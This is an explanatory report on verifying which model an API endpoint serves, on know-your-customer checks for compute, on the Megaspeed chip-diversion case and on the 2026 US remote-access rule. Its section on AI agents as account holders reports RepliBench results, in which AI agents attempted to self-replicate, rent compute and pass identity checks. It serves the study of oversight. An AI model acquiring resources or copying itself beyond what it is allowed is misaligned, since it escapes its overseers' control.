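Some routers abuse this position. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces, in which nine inserted malicious code and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. It also cites measurements of 39 resellers' endpoints, which showed shared access to stored prompts further up the chain. Some of the resellers probably shared suppliers that their customers couldn't see.

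### Marked answers and logged strings

A verifier could test whether a claimant controls a model by asking them to change its answers in an agreed way, such as ending every answer for the next five minutes with a word the verifier has just chosen. The verifier could also put a random string in a prompt and ask the claimant to find it in their logs. The word and the string are nonces, so someone with no access to the traffic would fail either test.

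But everyone in the chain has access to the traffic. The reseller and the router can both add the word to the provider's answers. The random string will reach the reseller, the router and the provider, and any of them may log it. A company that stores logs for one of them could find it too. Passing either test therefore proves that the claimant can read or change the traffic, but not that the claimant runs the model or that nobody else can do the same.

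### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An endpoint's answers can help identify the model behind it. Models choose each token partly at random, so two unaltered copies of the same model will give different answers to the same question. A verifier therefore has to compare many answers from the endpoint with many from a copy it trusts.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. Let *p* and *p*′ be two answers from the trusted copy, and *q* and *q*′ two from the endpoint. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The statistic is

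*M* = mean *k*(*p*, *p*′) + mean *k*(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*p*, *q*)

If the same model produced both sets, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and *M* is close to zero. If different models produced them, *M* tends to be larger.

Suppose each side answers one prompt twice, and each word is one token. The trusted copy writes "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint writes "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Each side's two answers match at two positions. The four pairs that take one answer from each side have 1, 0, 0 and 1 matches, an average of 0.5. So *M* = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

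To find out whether 3 is unusually large, the verifier mixes the answers, divides them again at random and recalculates *M*. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, which give 3, 0 and −3. The real division gives the highest value, but chance alone would produce that one time in three, so four answers are far too few to justify accusing anyone.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In simulations, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than US$1. Liang had co-founded one of the companies, Together AI. Its endpoints all passed, but the company didn't see the results before publication.

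A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because the test also detects watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) and quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. Many providers quantise models to save money.

### Audits of unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three services. A fingerprinting program sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the best match was a model other than the one advertised.

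In tests on six endpoints whose models were known, the program wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. The two-sample test had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.67 per cent, but missed 18.67 per cent of substitutions. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, the program would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, so most of the 11 failures are probably real.

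The program is less reliable at identifying the substitute model. It matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. A model that small should have done much worse.

An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint test and still serve its customers badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, but it scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions, compared with 84 per cent through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for other ways that gateways might cut costs. They told a model its name and the user's preference early in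 a 25-turn conversation and asked for both at the end, a test that a gateway will fail if it secretly drops old messages. They found silent model substitutions, lost memory and incorrect bills among ten commercial gateways.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models at 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They used factual questions that the real models answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. This is only weak evidence that cheaper relays are worse (*p* = 0.07), because the sample was small and chosen for convenience. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy.

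Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven results changed. A relay can switch suppliers at any time, so a pass soon becomes outdated. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The relays were either adding hidden text to the prompts or inflating the count, and a customer can't tell which.

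### Where the tests fail

Quantised copies are the hardest substitutes to recognise. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their quantised copies. The programs were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, although similar programs had told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. The copies also scored nearly as well as the originals on standard exams. A developer that licensed the full model to the Johor firm might still mind the substitution, even if an ordinary customer may not.

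A provider can also send only some requests to a substitute model. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantised copy gave a fifth of the answers, the two-sample test flagged the endpoint about 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate for an endpoint that used only the advertised model.

Mixtures of clearly different models are easier to measure. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a model for random numbers, because each model produces its own pattern of answers. Suppose the real model gives an unusual answer 2 per cent of the time and the substitute 42 per cent. If 14 per cent of the endpoint's answers are unusual, the share from the substitute is about (14 − 2) / (42 − 2), or 30 per cent. For pairs of models that were different enough, the method detected a 30 per cent mixture 85 per cent of the time. But it also found differences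 in 14 of 15 comparisons between companies serving the same model, which the researchers attributed to quantisation and calculation software. A verifier that treated every difference as grounds for rejection would therefore reject nearly all companies, including those serving the right model.

Hidden prompts cause similar trouble. A provider may add one to each request, such as "You are a helpful assistant", which changes the wording of the answers without changing the model. *AgentProv* (2026) tests a model's choice of tools rather than its wording. On nine endpoints at the router OpenRouter, it accepted seven, while the two-sample test accepted one. Outsiders don't know which models answered, so the higher number isn't necessarily more accurate.

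*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for honest differences in settings. It runs the claimed model on each answer and calculates

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

where *s* is how surprising each token was to the model, *H* is the surprise it would expect on average and *σ*² is the variance. Temperature, the setting for how randomly a model chooses its tokens, shifts *z* for every answer, so the method looks for the temperature that brings the whole batch closest to zero. It then counts the answers with *z* still above 3. An honest endpoint with unusual settings should have few of these, but one that mixes in another model should have more.

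With 200 requests and 10 per cent substitution, *API-TAIL* had at least 69 per cent power in 13 of 16 trials, and it flagged each honest endpoint at most 6.9 per cent of the time. The two-sample test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, detected nothing. *API-TAIL* had no power in one trial, against an older version of the same model. It also requires a copy of the claimed model, so it can't be used to test GPT-6 Astra or Claude. The company designed both the method and the comparison, so an independent trial would be useful.

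A provider could defeat any of these methods by treating the verifier differently from its other customers. It could recognise a well-known exam question, or the verifier's account, and send only those requests to the real model. Verifiers can make this harder by using ordinary customers' accounts, taking prompts from real work and spreading the test over several weeks.

Even a perfect test would identify the model but not who runs it. If the Johor firm claims to run an open model that anyone can download, another company's copy will give the same kind of answers as the firm's own.

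### Attested serving and signed responses

A cooperative provider can offer better evidence, for example through attested serving, in which the hardware attestation covers the model's files as well as the software. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one H100. With 64 requests at once, the chip produced 2.9 per cent fewer tokens per second, and the first token of each answer took 16 per cent longer to arrive.

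A provider can sign each answer together with the request it received and the name of the model. A router that edits the prompt or replaces the answer can't produce a matching signature. *AEX* (2026) proposes a format for this and also allows a trusted gateway to sign. The industry still has to agree on how customers' software will find the right keys.

Honest routers sometimes need to change a request, for example to add safety instructions. In *VeriRouter* (2026), the router proves mathematically that it chose an eligible model and made only permitted additions, without revealing its private data. The provider then certifies the request it received and the answer it returned.

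| Method | What the customer learns | Who must cooperate | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *API-TAIL* | The answers look like the claimed model's | Nobody, but the tester needs a copy of the model | Under US$0.16 in charges and two to eight minutes on one AI chip, per 200 requests |
| Attested serving | Known software and model files produced the answer | Whoever runs the machine | 3 to 15 per cent fewer tokens per second |
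| Signed responses with *VeriRouter*'s proofs | A named provider vouches for the answer, and the router followed its rules | The provider and the router | 4.08 seconds per turn, or 0.11 if one proof covers the choice of model for a whole conversation |

Signed responses are the better choice for a customer who trusts the provider but not the companies in between. They add little when the provider itself makes the claim, because a provider such as the Johor firm could buy answers elsewhere, remove any signature and sign them itself. Attested serving would make that much harder, unless the firm extracted the keys from its own servers.

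### When the operator doesn't cooperate

Sometimes an investigator has no claim to check. Suppose they find a model answering at chat.example.net and want to know who runs it. Four kinds of record can help.

Public domain registration records usually show which company sold the domain, when it was sold and which DNS servers the domain uses, but they often omit the holder's name. The seller has contact and payment details, though a customer can give false ones.

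Certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue in public logs, and these logs can link one domain name to others. If the same certificate covers chat.example.net and shop.example.org, one party probably controlled both names when it was issued, and the shop's site may list a contact address. The link is weaker if a CDN requested the certificate, because some CDNs put unrelated customers on one certificate.

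The regional internet registries list the organisation responsible for each block of IP addresses. This may be the operator itself if it is a large company, but more often it is a telecoms company or cloud provider, which the investigator can then ask about the operator. If chat.example.net is behind a CDN, its IP address identifies only the CDN.

The hosting company's records are the most useful, because they can show which customer had the address at a given minute, how that customer paid and where they logged in from. Hosting companies normally keep these records confidential unless a court or the police require them. The customer in the records may be another reseller or the victim of an account theft.

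A large survey shows how often public information is not enough to identify who runs a model. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default only that computer can use it, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys. They found 175,108 openly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30 per cent were in China, according to The Hacker News.

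The researchers tried to sort the hosts by type of network, such as a large cloud provider or a home internet connection. Depending on the method, 16 or 19 per cent had no label, which is about 28,000 to 33,000 hosts if the percentages refer to individual hosts. SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The share that is hard to trace to an operator from outside is probably larger, because a label such as "home internet" identifies the type of network and not the customer. Most of the labelled hosts may be just as hard to trace. The survey didn't measure how many operators an investigator could name.

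Testing the models would add little, because many hosts ran similar ones. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families however the researchers counted, and 48 per cent of hosts had a model in the same compressed format. The researchers also saw 36 per cent of hosts only once, though some of these may have been home computers whose addresses had changed.

The company that owns the network can sometimes forward a message to its customer without revealing the customer's name. An operator who replies can then answer a challenge like any other claimant. If nobody replies, a cloud company can switch off the server, but SentinelLABS points out that this option often doesn't exist for a machine in someone's home.

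## Identifying the owner behind a customer

A hosting company's records may show which customer rented a server, but that customer can be a company that someone else recently set up. Know your customer (KYC) checks are meant to identify the people behind such a company. Banks developed these checks to detect money laundering, and chip sellers and cloud providers now use versions of them.

### A KYC check for compute

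Suppose Selat Compute, an invented company in Kuala Lumpur, wants to rent 512 of the Johor firm's chips for a year. The Johor firm is now the verifier, and its check has six steps:

1. It identifies the company by its legal name, registration number and address, and asks who is authorised to sign for it.
2. It verifies these details by getting Selat's entry directly from the company register and telephoning a director at a number it found independently.
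3. It traces ownership by asking who owns Selat, who owns those owners, and so on until it reaches people. It also asks who can appoint directors or block decisions, since someone can control a company without owning shares.
4. It screens every name it has found against government lists, such as the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.
5. It establishes the purpose, which means asking what Selat will run on the chips, for which customers and with whose money.
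6. It monitors the account, and repeats the earlier steps if the owners, the payer or the pattern of use changes.

A company's register entry is evidence that the company exists, but weaker evidence of who owns it, because many registers record what companies file without checking it. A nominee, who holds shares for someone else, can appear there as the owner. Screening by name can also fail because the same Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so the verifier needs registration numbers and dates of birth to avoid missing a match or accusing the wrong person.

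The source of a customer's money is often harder to disguise than its shareholdings. At US$2 per chip per hour, Selat's contract would cost about US$9 million a year. If Selat has ten employees and almost no revenue, someone else must be paying, and the Johor firm should find out who before it gives Selat a login.

### One chain of ownership, three answers

Suppose the documents show that Kallang Holdings, in Singapore, owns 60 per cent of Selat and a Malaysian founder owns the other 40. Two companies with head offices in Shenzhen own Kallang. Harbour Group has 55 per cent and Delta Devices has 45. Delta is on the Entity List, but Harbour isn't.

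A headquarters test asks where the customer has its head office. Selat's is in Kuala Lumpur, so it passes.

An ultimate-parent test traces control up through a customer's owners. Harbour holds a majority stake in Kallang, which holds a majority stake in Selat, so Harbour is the ultimate parent. A rule that excludes customers with a Chinese parent would exclude Selat.

A customer fails the 50 per cent test, in the form BIS adopted in September 2025, if listed companies own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. Selat passes because Delta owns less than half of Kallang.

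Now suppose Harbour sells 5 per cent of Kallang's shares to Delta, and each has half:

| Test | Delta owns 45 per cent of Kallang | Delta owns 50 per cent of Kallang |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Selat passes | Selat passes |
| Ultimate parent | Selat fails, because Harbour controls Kallang | Depends on whether either shareholder controls Kallang |
| 50 per cent | Selat passes | Selat fails |

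The test works one company at a time. Kallang counts as listed because Delta owns half of it, and Selat then counts as listed because Kallang owns 60 per cent of it. A verifier that multiplied the two percentages would find that Delta's indirect share of Selat is only 30 per cent and clear Selat by mistake.

Tracing the people behind a company does require multiplying the shareholdings along the chain. Many KYC rules count anyone with at least 25 per cent as a beneficial owner. If a woman in Shenzhen owns 80 per cent of Harbour, her share of Selat before the sale is 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.6, or 26.4 per cent. After the sale it is 24 per cent, so she no longer has to be listed, although she may have as much influence as before. Good rules therefore also count anyone who exercises substantial control, whatever their shareholding.

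It's unclear whether the US 50 per cent test is in force. The government suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears* lists a 2026 notice extending a suspension, probably this one. A seller should confirm that the notice covers this test before relying on it, and shouldn't ignore a listed company's 50 per cent stake in a customer even if the test is suspended.

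### KYC rules for cloud providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks for the largest AI workloads. They argued that controlling access to rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales. A provider can limit a customer's computing or cut it off at any time, whereas a seller has little control over a chip after delivery.

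The scheme has four parts. The government would set a threshold of computing power, high enough to spare ordinary customers, and revise it as technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would build up the staff and expertise to run the scheme. It would also persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise move to a provider abroad.

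The threshold is the main protection for privacy, because few customers train models at that scale. It also creates the main loophole. A customer can split a project among several providers, or among several companies that appear unrelated, and keep each part below the threshold. Adding up one customer's use then requires tracing ownership.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that covered many more customers. US providers of infrastructure as a service, the renting out of computers and storage over the internet, would have had to find out which of their customers were foreign and verify who those customers were. For each foreign customer they would have collected:

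- the name and address, and for a company also its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment;
- email addresses and telephone numbers;
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the times of access.

The proposal defined a beneficial owner as anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the customer or has substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed. They could have designed their own verification procedures to suit the risk, and those with a good programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption.

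A separate part on AI would have required providers to tell the department within 15 days if they knew that a foreign customer's work could result in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have described the customer, the estimated number of computing operations, the planned dates and the measures protecting the model from theft.

The proposal left the technical definition of such a model for later. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so a cluster that fast would need roughly 100,000 H100s. The Johor firm's 1,024 would take about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A cluster of this size would never have triggered a report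 under that threshold, so the government could have learned about its customers only through the identity checks.

Resellers were an obvious gap, so the proposal made US providers responsible for them. A provider would have had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, and stop dealing with any that refused. Foreign resellers would also have reported large training runs to the US provider, which would have passed the reports on. This is sensible because only the reseller knows its customers, but the least trustworthy company in a chain may then be the one that records who the customers are.

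Critics objected that providers would have to question all their customers, Americans included, to find the foreign ones, and would then hold large collections of identity documents and access records that thieves could steal. Foreign customers who disliked this could choose a non-American provider. The cost would also have fallen hardest on small hosting companies, which may earn only a few dollars a month from an account. These objections are much stronger when the customer rents a cheap web server than when the customer rents 512 H100s. Applying the rule only above a minimum amount of computing power, as Egan and Heim recommended, would address most of them, but it would make the rule less effective against ordinary hackers, who don't need much.

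No final version of the rule appears to have followed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021. The US rule of November 2026 instead attaches duties to chip exports and takes into account where both the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, according to MeriTalk.

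### Megaspeed's owners on paper

Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud suspected of diverting chips to China, is a good test of these methods because so many parties checked it. It began in September 2015 as 7Road International. Bloomberg, quoted in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, describes it as the spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. Company records show that in March 2023 it took its present name and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's managing director from that March until November, is also known as Huang Le. In November 2023 the newly formed Swiftdata became Megaspeed's sole owner. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is now the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

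Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as an official cloud partner four days after Swiftdata bought it, according to Thairath, a Thai news site retelling Bloomberg's findings. A headquarters test would have found nothing wrong, since Megaspeed's registered office was in Singapore. Screening its name would have found nothing either, because Megaspeed wasn't added to the Entity List until three years later. But the register showed a new parent with no history and a second change of owner in eight months. Although those facts don't prove that anyone was hiding, they were reason enough to ask who owned Swiftdata and who was paying for the chips, and to wait for documents.

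In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported Nvidia's assurance that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China. Even if correct, this reveals little about who ultimately owns the company. Its registered shareholder was Swiftdata, a Singapore company, and at every level above Swiftdata, the named owner could be a nominee for someone else.

C4ADS, a US research group that investigates illicit networks, found a web of ultimate beneficial owners behind Megaspeed that "may have ties" to China (C4ADS, 2026). This doesn't establish that anyone in China controls the company. Tom's Hardware reports links to shell companies in Shanghai. If investigators traced control to one of them, Megaspeed would fail an ultimate-parent test but still pass a headquarters test.

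Who ran the company is as important as who owned it. Singapore's home ministry says Alice Huang was under investigation because she was Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and a key controller at the time. But according to the register, she stopped being a director in November 2023, and the company says she left it altogether on 30 August 2025. Singapore's police concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that she had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations, but that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role. The authorities gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning.

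A check of shareholdings or the list of directors could therefore have missed someone the Singapore authorities considered a controller. The 2024 proposal's "substantial control" test would have covered her, but only if the provider had found out what she did. The provider might have learned this by asking who negotiated the contracts, who could approve payments and whom the staff reported to.

The registered addresses were another warning sign. The Straits Times visited the address that Swiftdata had registered in April 2026 and found an interior design firm. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Indonesian company wasn't on the tenant list at its registered address in Jakarta and used the office of another data-centre firm. Many honest companies register their accountant's address, so neither finding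 is strong evidence of wrongdoing. But visiting an address takes an afternoon, which is little effort before a sale worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Alibaba as lender and customer

Alibaba was connected to Megaspeed through Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. In 2024, Apex made a loan to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, secured on Speedmatrix's entire business. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Speedmatrix had assets of about US$2.14 billion at the end of that year. The companies' filings don't disclose how much the security covers. Alibaba was also a major customer of Megaspeed, and the Financial Times reported that Megaspeed used the relationship to help it become an official Nvidia partner.

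None of the three ownership tests would have detected any of this, because a lender isn't a shareholder, though it may still have a great deal of power over the borrower. A company that has borrowed from its largest customer and pledged everything it owns as collateral can't easily refuse that customer's requests. A KYC check should therefore cover loans and pledges as well as shares, including what the lender can demand if the borrower defaults or wants to sell equipment. In this case the filings named Apex, so a seller who looked for secured lenders could have found it.

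Finding Apex would have shown that a Chinese technology group had a large interest in Speedmatrix's success, but not that chips had gone to China or even that anyone had broken a rule. US rules at the time allowed companies to rent chips located outside China to Chinese customers, and Nvidia considered such business good for American leadership in AI, as Thairath reports.

Alibaba denies wrongdoing. It says the later blacklisting of Apex was "erroneous" because Apex has never diverted advanced chips subject to US export restrictions, and it intends to challenge the decision. This response addresses the smuggling accusation but not how much influence the loan gave Apex over Speedmatrix.

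### Were all the chips there?

Malaysian and Indonesian customs data suggest that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least US$4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were from the recent Blackwell series. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* reports a separate count by the trade-data company ImportGenius, which attributes at least US$4.8 billion of equipment to the Malaysian company alone between June 2024 and February 2026. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

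Epoch AI summarises Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres contained tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Nvidia disagreed. In December 2025 it said it had identified "substantially" all the products, according to Crypto News Navigator, which also retells Bloomberg's reporting. By November 2026 Jensen Huang was saying Nvidia had counted every one. If "substantially" meant 95 per cent, 6,800 chips would still have been unaccounted for in December. Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing the number of serial numbers it shipped, the number it read from working chips, and the date and place of each reading.

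Other evidence is harder to interpret. US inspectors who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 reportedly found servers that should have been running still sealed in their crates. The buyer may have been waiting for electricity or preparing to send them elsewhere. Crypto News Navigator also describes a 2024 investor presentation in which Megaspeed claimed a very large cluster "in a specific area", which it didn't name. Investigators then found that a Chinese company with the same branding was advertising jobs near a Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia chips. This would justify asking directly where the cluster was, though shared branding doesn't prove shared ownership or that the chips existed.

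Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local premises early in 2026 at the FBI's request. An unnamed official told The Straits Times that they found apparently unused server racks and no AI chips. The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and much of it then to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are the stronger part of this account, because officers saw them. The rest is one anonymous person's report of what investigators believe, and it is hard to believe that a private jet carried the whole quantity. A server with eight chips normally weighs more than 100 kg, so half of the 136,000 chips would weigh over 800 tonnes in their servers. The official's allegation also conflicts with Nvidia's own sightings of large numbers of servers in Malaysia.

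Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over the previous six months had confirmed there was no evidence of violations. The Malaysian ministry denied that it had cleared the company. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* adds that the minister had earlier said he had seen no evidence of a breach of Malaysian law. The two positions are compatible, since an official can finish a routine visit without finding a violation or looking for one.

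### The June 2025 check and the blacklisting

The US Commerce and Justice departments gave their own account in a joint statement dated 16 November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singapore law enforcement officers carried out an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

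A visit to the Singapore company could show who spoke for Megaspeed, what its records contained and whether its explanations were consistent. The New York Times found two employees in the office on a weekday. But the servers were in other countries, so a visit there alone couldn't establish how many chips there were. Combined with Nvidia's sales records, it could give investigators a list of serial numbers to look for in Malaysia and Indonesia. The joint statement doesn't say whether they did that.

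It also doesn't explain why Nvidia made the "no sell" decision. Nvidia gave its assurance about shareholders four months after that decision, so the absence of Chinese shareholders evidently wasn't enough for Nvidia to keep selling. A landlord or bank that had heard only the assurance would have thought much better of Megaspeed than one that knew about the list.

In the statement, the two departments promise to pursue Megaspeed as far as the law allows if it has committed crimes, but they announce no charges. They mention 17 defendants charged with smuggling chips in six separate investigations. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people over servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone on to somewhere other than their declared destination. The home ministry says none of the people under investigation has been in Singapore since the investigations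 began.

On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its AI chips and review its compliance. The inventory would be valuable if the lawyers read serial numbers from running machines and compared them with Nvidia's sales records. It would be more convincing if the US government, rather than Megaspeed, had chosen the firm.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List: Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries including Speedmatrix, the Thai subsidiary and Apex. A US company now needs a licence to supply any of them, and the department will probably refuse it. In the 17 months between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and this announcement, anyone who screened the company's name against the list would have found no match.

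Lawmakers asked why the listing had taken so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly on 13 November that Megaspeed still wasn't listed, and asked whether Nvidia knew its customer. According to the Federal Register, a committee of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, normally decides on additions to the list. Foreign policy can slow such decisions. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid damaging relations with China. A company's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the government has no concerns about it.

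Megaspeed's Indonesian company, whose premises the police had searched, isn't among the seven. Megaspeed owns it, so a 50 per cent test would automatically extend the restrictions to it. If that test is suspended, a seller who compares only names won't find a match. But BIS says that any dealings with a listed company should be a warning sign, and a careful seller would treat dealings with its subsidiary the same way.

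Experts also disagree about what the listing achieves. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the former US official Chris McGuire points out that the entry lacks "Footnote 4", a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. He thinks the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases because most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. The article counters that a separate US rule already covers the most advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that licence applications from listed companies face a presumption of refusal. That seems right for the most advanced chips, but weaker ones may still get through.

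### When the landlords leave

Data-centre landlords and their lenders were monitoring Megaspeed for their own reasons. Nine months before the blacklisting, Bridge Data Centres gave Megaspeed's capacity in Malaysia to Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company. US banks that had lent to the site then tightened the wording of their loan documents. On 24 November another landlord, DayOne, began telling its lenders that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit that had rented 18 megawatts. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne plans to finish within 90 days and that its planned public share sale is on hold.

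A landlord can see things that a company register doesn't contain, including how much electricity the tenant uses, who visits and when lorries collect equipment, but it stops seeing them when it ends the contract. Bridge's letter to lenders gave no reason for the change, and Nvidia wouldn't say whether it had known, according to Free Malaysia Today. A landlord ending a contract could record the departing servers' serial numbers and destination address, and offer both to the authorities. Contracts for large clusters could require these steps before a tenant leaves.

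### AI agents as account holders

KYC checks assume that a person or company is applying for the account. An AI agent can fill in forms, write emails and pay bills, so the applicant may now be a program acting for someone or without anyone's permission.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether AI agents had the abilities they would need to copy themselves to other computers, including obtaining money and computing power. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 groups, and many of the tasks are simulations. The strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. Agents could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

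That result offers little reassurance today. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and AISI later reported that success rates on tasks of this kind had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. Identity checks that depend on a photograph or a short video also get easier to fool as image-generation software improves. And the tests examined whether agents could pass a check alone, which an agent wouldn't need to do if it had a human accomplice or access to an account that someone had already verified.

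Providers shouldn't reject every application submitted by a program, since many companies will use agents for routine purchasing. They can require a named person or company to accept responsibility for the account, and confirm this through a contact that the applicant didn't supply. For a large cluster, an employee of the provider could also meet the customer's director in person. This would be too expensive for small accounts, but a provider can limit how much computing they get until someone has completed a fuller check. The limit should cover all accounts that share a payer or an owner, because the tedium of opening a hundred small accounts is less likely to deter an agent than a person.

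## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

For several years, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced US AI chips could apparently rent them in other countries. In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for sending such chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule didn't specify whether it covered a data centre in a country such as Malaysia that kept the chips and sold computing time to a Chinese company. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

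BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted this kind of rental since 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already obey it, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the restrictions on shipping chips. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual statement of authorship as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

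### What section 744.24 covers

The main new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides applications case by case.

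The control applies to AI chips such as the H100, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The export lists cover these under 3A090 (except 3A090.c), 4A090 and some related entries. Building US chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the control. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of US content, but a company that knows about the restricted use can't use that exemption here.

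A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group consists of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Selat Compute, the invented Kuala Lumpur customer whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, would be covered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes covered companies more broadly, including companies located in those countries and companies that someone there owns or controls. Most other law firms give the narrower definition.

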